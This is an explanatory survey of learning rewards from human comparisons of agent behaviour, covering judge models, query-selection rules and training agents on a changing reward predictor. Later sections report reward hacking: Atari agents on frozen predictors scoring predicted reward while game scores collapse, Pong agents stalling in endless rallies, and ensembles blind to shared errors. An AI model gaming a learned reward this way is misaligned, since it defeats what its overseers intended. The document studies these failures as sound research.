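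The size of rewards is also hard to recover. Ibarz's group pointed out that comparing a reward of 10 with 11 gets the same answer as comparing 10 with 100. A judge who never errs therefore reveals only the order of the rewards, but one who makes mistakes can also reveal how far apart they are. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, she picks 11 over 10 only 73 percent of the time but picks 100 over 10 almost always, so asking her often enough would reveal the size of the gap from her error rate.

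Knowing the order of outcomes is not always enough to determine the best policy. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and of losing 10. Gambling is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, but −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should gamble in the first case and take the safe action in the second. A perfect judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the judge's answers can't be used to tell which policy is right.

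*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out these limits in general. It groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. More data can narrow the choice to one group but no further. This is acceptable if every reward function in that group gives the same result for the purpose at hand, such as finding the best policy.

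Their results for comparisons depend on what the judge sees and how the judge errs:

- If the judge errs as in the Bradley–Terry model and compares all possible stretches of behaviour, infinitely many answers determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment.
- If the judge compares only complete trajectories, the reward can also differ by "potential shaping", which pays the agent in advance for reaching promising states and takes the payment back later. Shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best.
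- If the judge never errs, the answers reveal order but generally not size. Skalse and colleagues single this out as the case where the learned reward may lead to the wrong policy even in the environment where the judge gave the answers.

The first result is consistent with the point about the constant because Skalse's proof allows comparisons between stretches of any length, while the 2017 judges compared only clips of equal length. The proof even allows comparing a single step with nothing at all, which shows directly whether the step is worth more or less than zero.

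The proof also assumes that the exact probability of each answer is known, which would require asking the judge about the same pair many times. A real run has a few hundred or a few thousand answers, nearly all about different pairs. The correction for random answers also makes large gaps hard to tell apart, since a gap of 5 predicts 94.4 percent agreement and a gap of 50 predicts 95 percent. The result also depends on the exact pattern of errors, because most other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the sizes of the gaps in this way. The theorems are best read as upper limits on what can be learned from comparisons. In practice, the penalty on large weights determines much of what the answers leave undetermined.

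Comparisons cannot constrain the reward for events that were impossible during training. If a robot trained in simulation meets such an event in the real world, the predicted reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The problem is worse for rewards learned from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in how the environment responds can leave such a reward essentially unconstrained wherever the change applies.

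### Do people add up rewards?

All of this assumes that the judge prefers the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues dispute this in a 2022 paper. In the grid world where the agent loses a point for each step, one clip might show it taking two steps towards the goal and another might show it taking two steps away. Both totals are −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, yet almost anybody would pick the first clip.

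Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0, since it wastes no steps. The clip that moves away has a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the extra distance it then has to cover. The rival model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's total with minus its regret. It predicts that 98 percent of judges will pick the clip that approaches the goal.

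The difference matters most when a clip ends in a bad situation that hasn't yet reduced the reward. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. If the first clip stops just before the impact, only the second car has lost any reward, so the car about to crash has the higher summed reward.

To test the two models on people, the researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell's group later used, in a version where a player who hits a sheep loses 50 points and the episode ends. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

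Using the game's true reward, they tested how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds to giving people's actual answers probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent. The regret model predicted better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", and the loss on each such answer is at least 0.69.

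A second analysis gives more direct evidence. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how good the start and end positions were (a correlation of at least 0.3), which summed reward can't explain.

The researchers also fitted reward functions to the answers and tested the resulting driving. With about 180 answers or more, both the regret model and the summed-reward model always led to near-optimal policies. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. This comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving.

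In theory, regret also removes the ambiguities described above. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behaviour is best, and when it does, the regrets change and so do the answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from a judge who follows the regret model always identify the best policies, even if the judge never errs.

The model assumes that the judge can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is doubtful for contractors who have played an Atari game for five minutes. It also takes a lot of computation to fit, because regret depends on the best policy for the reward function being learned, and that policy changes with every adjustment. Knox's group got around this by computing a library of policies in advance and using a reward that was a weighted sum of known features, which the deep networks of 2017 don't have.

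The 2017 method assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, so it is surprising that it works if they judge regret. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023. If the answers follow regret, a network fitted under the summed-reward assumption learns the advantage of each action. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state, and for any other action it is negative by the amount of future reward lost. The same policies maximise summed advantage and true reward. An agent can also learn them faster from advantages, because each advantage already includes the action's later consequences. In tests on 100 grid worlds with synthetic answers, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

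This only works if the best action in each state gets a value of zero, and equal-length comparisons don't guarantee that. If the errors make some loop of actions worth more than zero, the agent will repeat it forever. If they make every loop worth less than zero, it will end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests comparing an agent that maximised the sum of the fitted values with one that took the highest-valued action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the value of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. They warn against concluding that summed reward is a safe assumption. Still, their results suggest that much of the harm from a wrong model of the judge comes from episode endings, which the 2017 team had removed.

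Two later papers examine how the judge evaluates what comes after the clip. People seldom know the best policy, so in one of these papers, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy assume that the judge adds to the clip's reward whatever further reward she believes will follow. They show that an agent can in principle infer the judge's goals from her choices, however wrong her beliefs are.

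Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference between good decisions and good luck with a delivery vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, where one of the possible exits has a sheep on it. Someone who judges by results prefers a vehicle that took this gamble and came out in a good place over one that drove sensibly but ended up worse off, while someone who judges by regret prefers the sensible driving. The 2022 experiment couldn't distinguish these two ways of judging because nothing in its version of the game happened by chance.

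The same group found that the standard people use is easy to shift. In an experiment with 124 people, some saw each path's total points next to it, some saw its regret, and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their answers shifted significantly towards whichever number they saw. Reward functions fitted to those answers also produced near-optimal driving more often in almost every comparison. A real project can't display these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function it is trying to learn. It can train its judges, though, and summed reward has an advantage there because people who had learned to add up points in the delivery game also did so in an unfamiliar game, while the training of those taught to judge decisions didn't carry over.

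## Choosing which pairs of clips to ask about

An Atari run of 50 million time steps contains two million separate clips, which form about two trillion possible pairs. The contractors judged 5,500 of these pairs. Christiano and colleagues chose them by looking for disagreement among an ensemble of three reward predictors. If the predictions for a pair differ, at least one predictor must be wrong, and the contractor's answer should help correct it.

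### The 2017 rule

The selection works in four steps.

1. The system cuts clips from the agent's own trajectories and pairs them up, making ten times as many pairs as the judge will see.
2. For each candidate pair, each of the three predictors gives a probability that the first clip will win, using the formula that turns clip totals into preferences.
3. The system computes the variance of the three probabilities, which is the average squared distance from their mean.
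4. It sends the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance to the judge.

The 2017 paper doesn't make clear whether the second step yields probabilities or just predicted winners. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, applied the same idea to text summaries and specified probabilities. With only three predictors, predicted winners would give a poor ranking, because the variance could only be 0 (if all three agree) or 0.22 (if they split).

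Christiano and colleagues used disagreement only to choose which pairs the judge saw, and set the number of pairs with a preset schedule. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons (175 out of 700) came from an untrained policy at the very start. After that, the rate of questions fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. The Atari tasks started with 500 comparisons, and the rate then fell more slowly. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good predictor early on, but they needed to keep some questions for behaviour the agent would discover later.

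With a fixed quota, the system sends the top tenth of the candidate pairs to people for comparison and discards the rest, whether the predictors agree about all of the pairs or disagree about all of them.

The alternative is to ask only when uncertainty is high enough, as Daniel did with a robot hand in 2014. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies this approach to language models. It describes each response by a list of d features and measures how far apart two responses are in directions that past comparisons have not covered. If that distance is below a threshold, the algorithm skips the question and leaves the policy unchanged. This keeps the number of questions to at most the order of d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response and a worse one. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*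 (2023) uses a threshold rule as a baseline for robots, asking a question whenever the estimated value of the best action varies too much across plausible reward functions.

A threshold reduces the number of questions asked late in training, when most answers are predictable. But someone has to choose the threshold, and it is hard to book contractors without knowing how many questions there will be.

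### Model uncertainty and judgement noise

Suppose there are three candidate pairs, and the predictors give these probabilities that the first clip wins:

| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.90, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.0004 | 0.390 | 0.386 | 0.004 |

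Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For an answer with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

The answers to pairs A and B are equally hard to predict, since the average prediction is 0.5 for both. For pair A, all three predictors give the first clip a 0.5 probability of winning, perhaps because two robots are hopping equally well. Because the predictors agree, the judge's answer provides no evidence about which of them is best. The uncertainty in pair A is judgement noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more comparisons won't remove it. For pair B, one predictor gives the first clip a low probability of winning and another gives it a high one, so the judge's answer is evidence for one over the other. The uncertainty in pair B is therefore model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Pair C has little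 uncertainty of either kind.

The last column of the table separates the two kinds of uncertainty by subtraction:

information gain = h(mean of the predictions) − mean of h(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which predictor was right. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, call this rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. They started from a different goal, finding the question whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly would require updating the model once for every candidate question and possible answer. But the information that an answer gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the answer. The calculation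 therefore needs only the predicted answers, and with two possible answers it takes very little compute.

The 2017 variance rule also gives pair A a score of zero and ranks B first, so it is a reasonable stand-in for information gain. But the two can differ for sets of predictions with the same variance. Predictions of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.70 have a variance of 0.02, as do predictions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.32. The information gain is 0.06 bits for the first set and 0.13 bits for the second, because a surprising answer to a question that looked nearly settled is strong evidence. The variance rule therefore favours pairs that look evenly matched on average more than information gain does.

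A rule that takes less computation uses a single predictor and picks the pairs for which its prediction has the highest entropy. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) include it as an option in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. The rule can't distinguish a hard choice from one the predictor hasn't learned enough to judge, because the predictor may output 0.5 in either case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the related point that uncertainty taken from the model of the human's answers measures noise in those answers, not what the learner has yet to find out. Houlsby and colleagues describe how, in ordinary classification, a learner using this rule keeps choosing examples near the boundary between two classes.

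The weakness matters less with a synthetic judge that never errs. Such a judge's answers have no noise unless two clips are exactly tied, so for any other pair, a prediction of 0.5 means that more training could improve the predictor. Tests with perfect synthetic answers may therefore make the entropy rule look better than it would with human judges.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a more serious version of the same problem in a method that was popular in robotics at the time. Volume removal picks the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible reward functions. For two clips, its score is

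1 − (p̄² + (1 − p̄)²)

where p̄ is the average predicted probability that the first clip wins. The score depends only on that average, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the mean. Pairs A and B both score 0.5, the maximum.

A pair of identical clips also scores 0.5 under volume removal, since the judge can only guess. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no pair can score higher, even though the answer reveals nothing about what the judge prefers. Volume removal works in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on one that scores lower but is more informative. Even then, its questions tend to be hard to answer. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the user would have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half but which nobody can answer by watching.

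The paper recommends choosing questions by information gain instead. Its second term penalises questions that the person would find hard, so the best questions are ones where the robot can't predict the answer but the person is sure of it. The robot doesn't need a separate measure of difficulty, provided its model of the person's mistakes is about right.

Their method can also determine when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. Someone has to put the penalty in the same units as the information, which means deciding how many seconds of a person's time a bit is worth.

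Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, avoid that exchange rate by dividing information by response time, which gives bits per second. They measured response times in a task about the sentiment of words. Labelling one word as positive or negative took 4.4 seconds and could yield at most 1 bit. Choosing the most positive or negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds and could yield up to 3 bits, which doubles the maximum rate. For pairs of clips of equal length, the two criteria would mostly agree, except that people may take longer over close calls, which would be another reason to avoid pairs like A.

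### Avoiding the same question twice

All of these rules score one question at a time, but the 2017 system sent questions in batches. The pairs with the highest variance may all show the same thing, such as a Hopper tipping backwards, so the first answer might make the rest redundant.

Pair B has an information gain of 0.35 bits, so adding up the scores gives 0.71 bits for two copies of it. The actual gain is 0.57 bits if the judge's errors on the two copies are independent, and lower still if she just repeats her first answer. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that adding up individual scores is the usual practice with BALD, since retraining a deep network after every answer takes too long. Its rule scores the batch jointly, so that overlapping information counts only once.

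Coverage rules tackle redundancy without using the predictions at all. They choose a set of pairs such that no candidate is far from its nearest chosen pair:

choose the set C to minimise the largest value, over all candidates x, of the distance from x to the nearest member of C

Finding the best set is hard, so Lee and colleagues use a greedy method that builds the set one pair at a time. This ensures variety but can include a pair like C, whose answer is already obvious. Their hybrid rule first keeps the candidates with the highest uncertainty, then chooses a varied set from them.

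### What the agent needs to know

Asking a person to compare two clips can make the reward function much more accurate and still do little to help the agent learn. For example, the predictors might give very different rewards to two ways of lying on the ground. The person's answer would improve those predictions, but an agent that is learning to run will soon stop lying on the ground, so it will rarely need them.

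The ideal is to ask the question whose answer would most improve the agent's eventual behaviour. If G(π) is the total true reward that policy π would collect, the expected value of information of a question is

Σ P(answer) × max over π of E[G(π) given that answer] − max over π of E[G(π)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Christiano and colleagues say they would have liked to use this and call their variance rule "a crude approximation". The obstacle is the maximum inside the sum. For each candidate question and each possible answer, the system would have to refit the predictor and train a new agent to see how well it does. For an Atari game, comparing ten candidate pairs with two possible answers each would take 20 training runs of about a day, or $500 of computing, to choose a single question.

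Researchers have therefore looked for less demanding ways to account for what the agent will use the answers for. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises BALD for choosing data by how much it reveals about a model's parameters, regardless of which predictions the model will have to make. In reinforcement learning, the predictions that matter are those needed to choose between good policies.

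Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make only four moves, and it doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. Learning the whole reward function would require questions about all four foods, but the robot can choose the best route after asking about just the apple and the corn.

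The paper's method, IDRL, does this in two steps. It keeps a set of candidate policies, each of which would be best under some plausible reward function. First it finds the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain. Then it picks the question whose answer would give the most information about that difference. The cherry contributes equally to both returns, so it cancels out of the difference.

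For deep networks, Lindner and colleagues treat only the last layer of the reward predictor as uncertain and keep three extra policies, which they update during training. Training these policies meant that a run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor instead of 20. They kept a preset question schedule like the one from 2017. They also warn that a reward function learned this way may generalise poorly to other environments. For example, if the robot gets a fifth move that lets it reach the pear, the learned reward function will contain no information about pears.

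For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a simpler method that always compares the response that currently looks best with either another strong response or the one that makes the outcome most uncertain. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix of these two choices. The method keeps the questions close to what the model is likely to produce, without training any extra policies.

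### Replacing the ensemble

The formula for information gain gives a good estimate only if the predictors represent the range of reward functions that fit the answers. Three networks are a small sample of that range, and each additional network has to be trained separately.

In September 2026, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published a replacement called PreferenceEKF. It maintains a probability distribution over the network's weights and draws as many predictors from it as needed. Their network has the same hidden layers as the 2017 robot predictor. A full description of how the uncertainties in its weights are related would need more than 16 million numbers, even for just the weights between those layers. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions:

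θ = Az + θ*

Here θ is the full set of weights, θ* is a starting point from a short initial training run, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The matrix A converts z into changes to the weights, along the directions in which the weights moved most during that run.

An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, estimates z and the uncertainty in that estimate. It updates both after each comparison, using only the new answer. To choose the next question, the system draws 100 versions of z, converts each into a network, and computes the information gain from the networks' predictions. Zhou and Biyik compared this method with an ensemble, which was about five times slower because it had to train five networks on all past answers each time.

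The filter describes uncertainty with a single bell curve. That suits one judge, but several judges with conflicting tastes might require a distribution with more than one peak. The system also chose its questions from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, whereas in the 2017 loop the agent's behaviour keeps changing. All 100 networks also share a starting point and the same 200 directions, so their predictions may agree only because this setup limits how the networks can differ.

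### Behaviour the agent has never produced

In the 2017 method, every candidate clip comes from the agent's own trajectories. If the Hopper has never tipped backwards, no candidate pair shows it doing so, however much the predictors would disagree about it. The judge therefore can't encourage a useful behaviour or discourage a dangerous one until the agent has done it.

IDRL eases this a little by also taking clips from its extra policies. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, go further and synthesise clips. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on random behaviour. It then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

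J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question and p(τ) is its probability under the environment model. With λ at zero, the search can produce sequences that a person can't make sense of. With λ too high, it produces only ordinary behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

- **Uncertainty** favours trajectories on which an ensemble disagrees. They measure disagreement by the average divergence of each member from the ensemble's mean, and they list information gain as an alternative they didn't try. The two are in fact algebraically the same.
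- **High predicted reward** shows the user what the predictor considers excellent, which exposes cases where it is wrong.
- **Low predicted reward** produces unsafe behaviour for the user to confirm as bad, without anything having to crash.
- **Novelty** favours trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled, which helps early on, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are still poor.

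Reddy and colleagues have the user label each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two clips, although they note that comparisons could work too. The approach depends on a model of the environment learned from random behaviour. In a difficult task, that behaviour may never get near the interesting parts, which leaves the model little data for simulating them.

### Errors that all the predictors share

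Disagreement also fails to reveal a mistake that every predictor makes. The three predictors used in 2017 had the same architecture and learned from resamples of the same answers. If the judge makes a mistake once, it may well cause disagreement, because there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one of the three resamples omits it. But if the judge makes the same mistake twenty times, all three resamples will almost certainly contain several examples of it, so the predictors will all learn it and agree.

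Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into formulas for language models that score text, and the algebra applies to any averaged scores. Suppose each of J predictors has an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is its own, independent of the others. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

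Disagreement here means the spread of the scores themselves. The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Three predictors with no shared error and Var(u) = 3 have a disagreement of 2, and the error of their average has a variance of 1. With Var(c) = 3 and Var(u) = 0.3, the disagreement falls to 0.2, which makes the ensemble look ten times more certain, but the error variance rises to 3.1.

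Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its predictors share. If every predictor overrates a clip by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if the clip really were that good, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

Adding more predictors doesn't remove a bias they all share. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy that is best for the biased reward. Making the members more different helps somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal got better results from language reward models that were pretrained separately than from ones that differed only in their final training, but even the separately pretrained models shared some errors.

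How to fix a shared error depends on its source. If the judge is mistaken, asking her again will produce the same wrong answer, however the system chooses its questions. But sometimes the judge would answer correctly, and the predictors have all generalised wrongly from her earlier answers. Random selection will occasionally pick such a pair, and her answer will correct the predictors. The variance rule will skip the pair as long as the predictors agree, because it looks just like pair C.

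## Training the agent while the reward predictor changes

Each round of comparisons changes the reward predictor, so the agent learns from a reward function that keeps changing. An action that earned a low reward an hour ago may earn a high one now. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a fixed reward function, and some perform poorly when it changes.

### Learning from fresh experience

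Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with a changing reward. These methods let the agent act for a short while, then make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the ones that turned out worse less likely.

For the Atari games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C). Here a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given observation onwards. The algorithm compares five steps of play with the critic's expectation:

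A = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(o₅) − V(o₀)

V is the critic's estimate, o₀ and o₅ are the observations before and after the five steps, and γ is 0.99. If A is positive, the update makes the first action more likely. Each update used 80 steps of play, five from each of 16 copies of the game running in parallel, and the algorithm then discarded those steps. The rewards in an update therefore came from the current predictor or one moments older.

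The critic is the part most vulnerable to changes in the predictor, because it learned from earlier rewards. Suppose a change in the predictor raises the reward of every step by 0.05. In an endless game this doesn't change which policy is best, but every value of V should now be higher by 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5. Until the critic learns the new values, A is about 0.25 too high for every action, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the agent does.

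Normalising the predicted rewards to a mean of zero removes shifts like this one. The team also scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the learning settings that worked with the real game scores. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, give the same two reasons for normalising: it gives the critic a steadier target, and settings such as the learning rate depend on the size of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues renormalised every 100,000 steps and found the choice of 0.05 important for stable training.

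The robots learned with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. TRPO relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. This usually works with a fixed reward, because the policy becomes less random only gradually, as the agent learns which actions are good. But if the reward changes after the policy has settled on a few actions, the agent may never try the ones that have become worthwhile. The team therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing actions more randomly, with a weight of 0.01, or 0.001 for the Swimmer robot. The bonus was the only setting they changed from values known to work with ordinary rewards.

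An untrained predictor gives arbitrary rewards, and an agent that maximises them may learn a bad policy and never recover. In the Atari experiments, the team therefore trained the predictor for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, before the agent began to learn.

The policy and the reward predictor both have to learn to interpret the same screen images. To avoid duplicating that learning, Ibarz's group tried sharing weights between the two networks, and also copying weights from the policy to the predictor. Both methods made training unstable.

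### Reusing old experience

Discarding each step after a single use is wasteful when the agent needs millions of them. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples, so one step can contribute to many updates. Each entry normally contains an observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.

Stored rewards become outdated when the predictor changes. Suppose the Hopper tipped backwards early in its backflip training, and the predictor gave the movement −0.3 per step. After a few hundred comparisons, the predictor gives the same movement +0.8, but the old entries still contain −0.3. The agent learns from a mixture of outdated and current rewards for the same behaviour.

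This is easy to fix, because the predictor needs only the observation and the action, and the buffer contains both. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) recompute the reward of every stored step each time the predictor changes. They tested this relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 synthetic comparisons. Over ten runs, relabelling improved the walking significantly, even without the exploration phase that PEBBLE normally runs before collecting any comparisons.

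Ibarz's group had already avoided the problem in 2018 by not storing rewards. Their agents used a form of deep Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Each time the algorithm drew a batch of 32 steps from its buffer of a million, it used the current predictor to compute their rewards. The group also kept the predictor fixed for 100,000 agent steps at a time, so the reward function changed 500 times over a full run.

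In both versions, the old reward still affects the agent, because its estimates of future reward were trained on the reward predictor's earlier outputs. These estimates need more training to reflect the predictor's current outputs.

The choice of algorithm made a large difference in individual Atari games, but no algorithm was best in all of them. With synthetic answers and no expert demonstrations, Ibarz's Q-learning agents scored about 100 in Breakout and 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agents scored 20 and 0. The 2017 agents did better in BeamRider (10,000 against 3,000) and Qbert (13,000 against 5,800), although they had fewer comparisons (5,500 against 6,800).

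Evidence from simulated robots favours reusing experience. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a version of the 2017 method updated to use a newer policy-gradient algorithm. Both methods used the same exploration phase and rule for choosing queries, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the learning algorithm. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, and its advantage was especially large on the robot-arm tasks.

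Relabelling is still used. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a traffic controller whose reward predictor learns from a language model's comparisons.

### Spreading the comparisons over a run

The 2017 schedule put most of the questions early in training. In the robotics tasks, the rate of questions was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far. It therefore fell to a quarter of its starting value after 6 million time steps and a tenth after 18 million.

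The Atari formula used 5 million in place of 2 million. Ibarz's group followed the same schedule, with 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. The rate for those 6,300 therefore fell from about 53 per 100,000 steps at the beginning of training to about 5 at the end, and only a quarter of them came in the second half.

In Atari, the 2017 team also trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new answers had enough influence once the total became large. The predictor cycled through these repeatedly, processing about one comparison for every ten agent steps, so each pass through a full buffer took about 30,000 steps. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the oldest 2,500 had been dropped, including all 500 from the untrained agent. Ibarz's group kept every comparison.

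The exact schedule of questions may not matter much. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with constant, falling and rising rates of questions, keeping the total the same. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first batch, and the rising one halved it. Over ten runs per setting, neither did much better than the constant rate in most environments.

This test used a synthetic judge that never makes mistakes. PEBBLE's exploration phase also produces varied behaviour before the first question, so an early shortage of comparisons could do less harm than it would to an agent that starts by acting randomly. Even so, there is little evidence that the 2017 formula is better than asking at a steady rate.

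### Stopping the comparisons early

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training does much more harm than choosing an imperfect schedule. When Christiano and colleagues tried it with synthetic answers, using 700 comparisons for each robot and about 5,000 for each Atari game, the agents performed poorly.

According to the team, the predictor learns only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour later moves away from the behaviour in the comparisons. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements over and over.

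The Pong result makes sense because an untrained agent constantly misses the ball and rarely scores. Comparisons of its clips give plenty of evidence that missing is bad, but little about what winning a point looks like. An endless rally avoids every event that the predictor has learned to penalise. With online feedback, the judge would soon compare clips of rallies with clips of points won, and her answers would teach the predictor that winning a point is better than continuing a rally.

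Ibarz's group tested a more favourable case. For each of nine Atari games, they took the reward predictor from their most successful run, after it had learned from all 6,800 comparisons. They froze the predictor and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards for 50 million steps.

None of the frozen predictors gave significantly better results than the original training, even though they gave the new agent a reward that was accurate from the start and never changed. This suggests that a changing reward is not much of a handicap in itself, at least with an algorithm that always uses current predictions.

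In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. The published learning curves cover one run per game, and in all three the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the predictor overrated, which is reward hacking.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute these loopholes partly to timing. Over 1,000 steps, their predictors generally matched the true reward well, but over 25 steps the match was worse. Since each answer applies to a whole clip, the predictor may assign reward slightly too early or too late. Suppose the predictor gives some of the reward for a treasure while the character is still walking up to it. An agent that repeatedly approaches and retreats can then collect more predicted reward than one that takes the treasure and moves on.

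During online training, the judge can mark reward hacking as bad once it appears often enough in the clips. Ibarz's group saw temporary episodes in which the predicted reward rose while the score fell, especially when the answers contained errors, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen predictors. They concluded that online feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari, though this depends on the judge recognising the bad behaviour.

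The correction can also be slow. Near the end of a run, the schedule provides only about five comparisons per 100,000 steps. If a new exploit appears in a fifth of the clips, and the system picks clips at random as Ibarz's did, about two of those five pairs will show it. Human answers arrived about every 1.2 million steps, so the agent had plenty of time to practise the exploit between them. Saving questions for late in training therefore has an advantage that average scores in simple tasks may not show.

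### Training a new agent on a finished reward

McKinney and colleagues studied the frozen-predictor problem in more detail. They ran the usual loop with synthetic answers, froze the finished reward function, and trained new agents on it from random starting weights. If the new agents fail where the original succeeded, the original agent's success depended on the order in which the reward function changed during its training.

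Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every run had 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds, but the researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds. The total ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. They did ten runs for each setting and trained five new agents on each finished reward.

More training between rounds improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps between rounds, the original agent soon ran well, so most of the clips compared showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the predictor in the longer runs fit the differences between good clips and learned too little about how a clumsy runner improves. The original agent no longer needed that information, but the new agents did.

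If this is right, dropping old Atari comparisons, as the 2017 team did, would make a finished predictor less useful for retraining. Dropping old comparisons can't fully explain such failures, since Ibarz's group dropped none and still had failures in three of nine games. McKinney's result also has limits, since longer training between rounds did not make the new agents worse in a small grid world.

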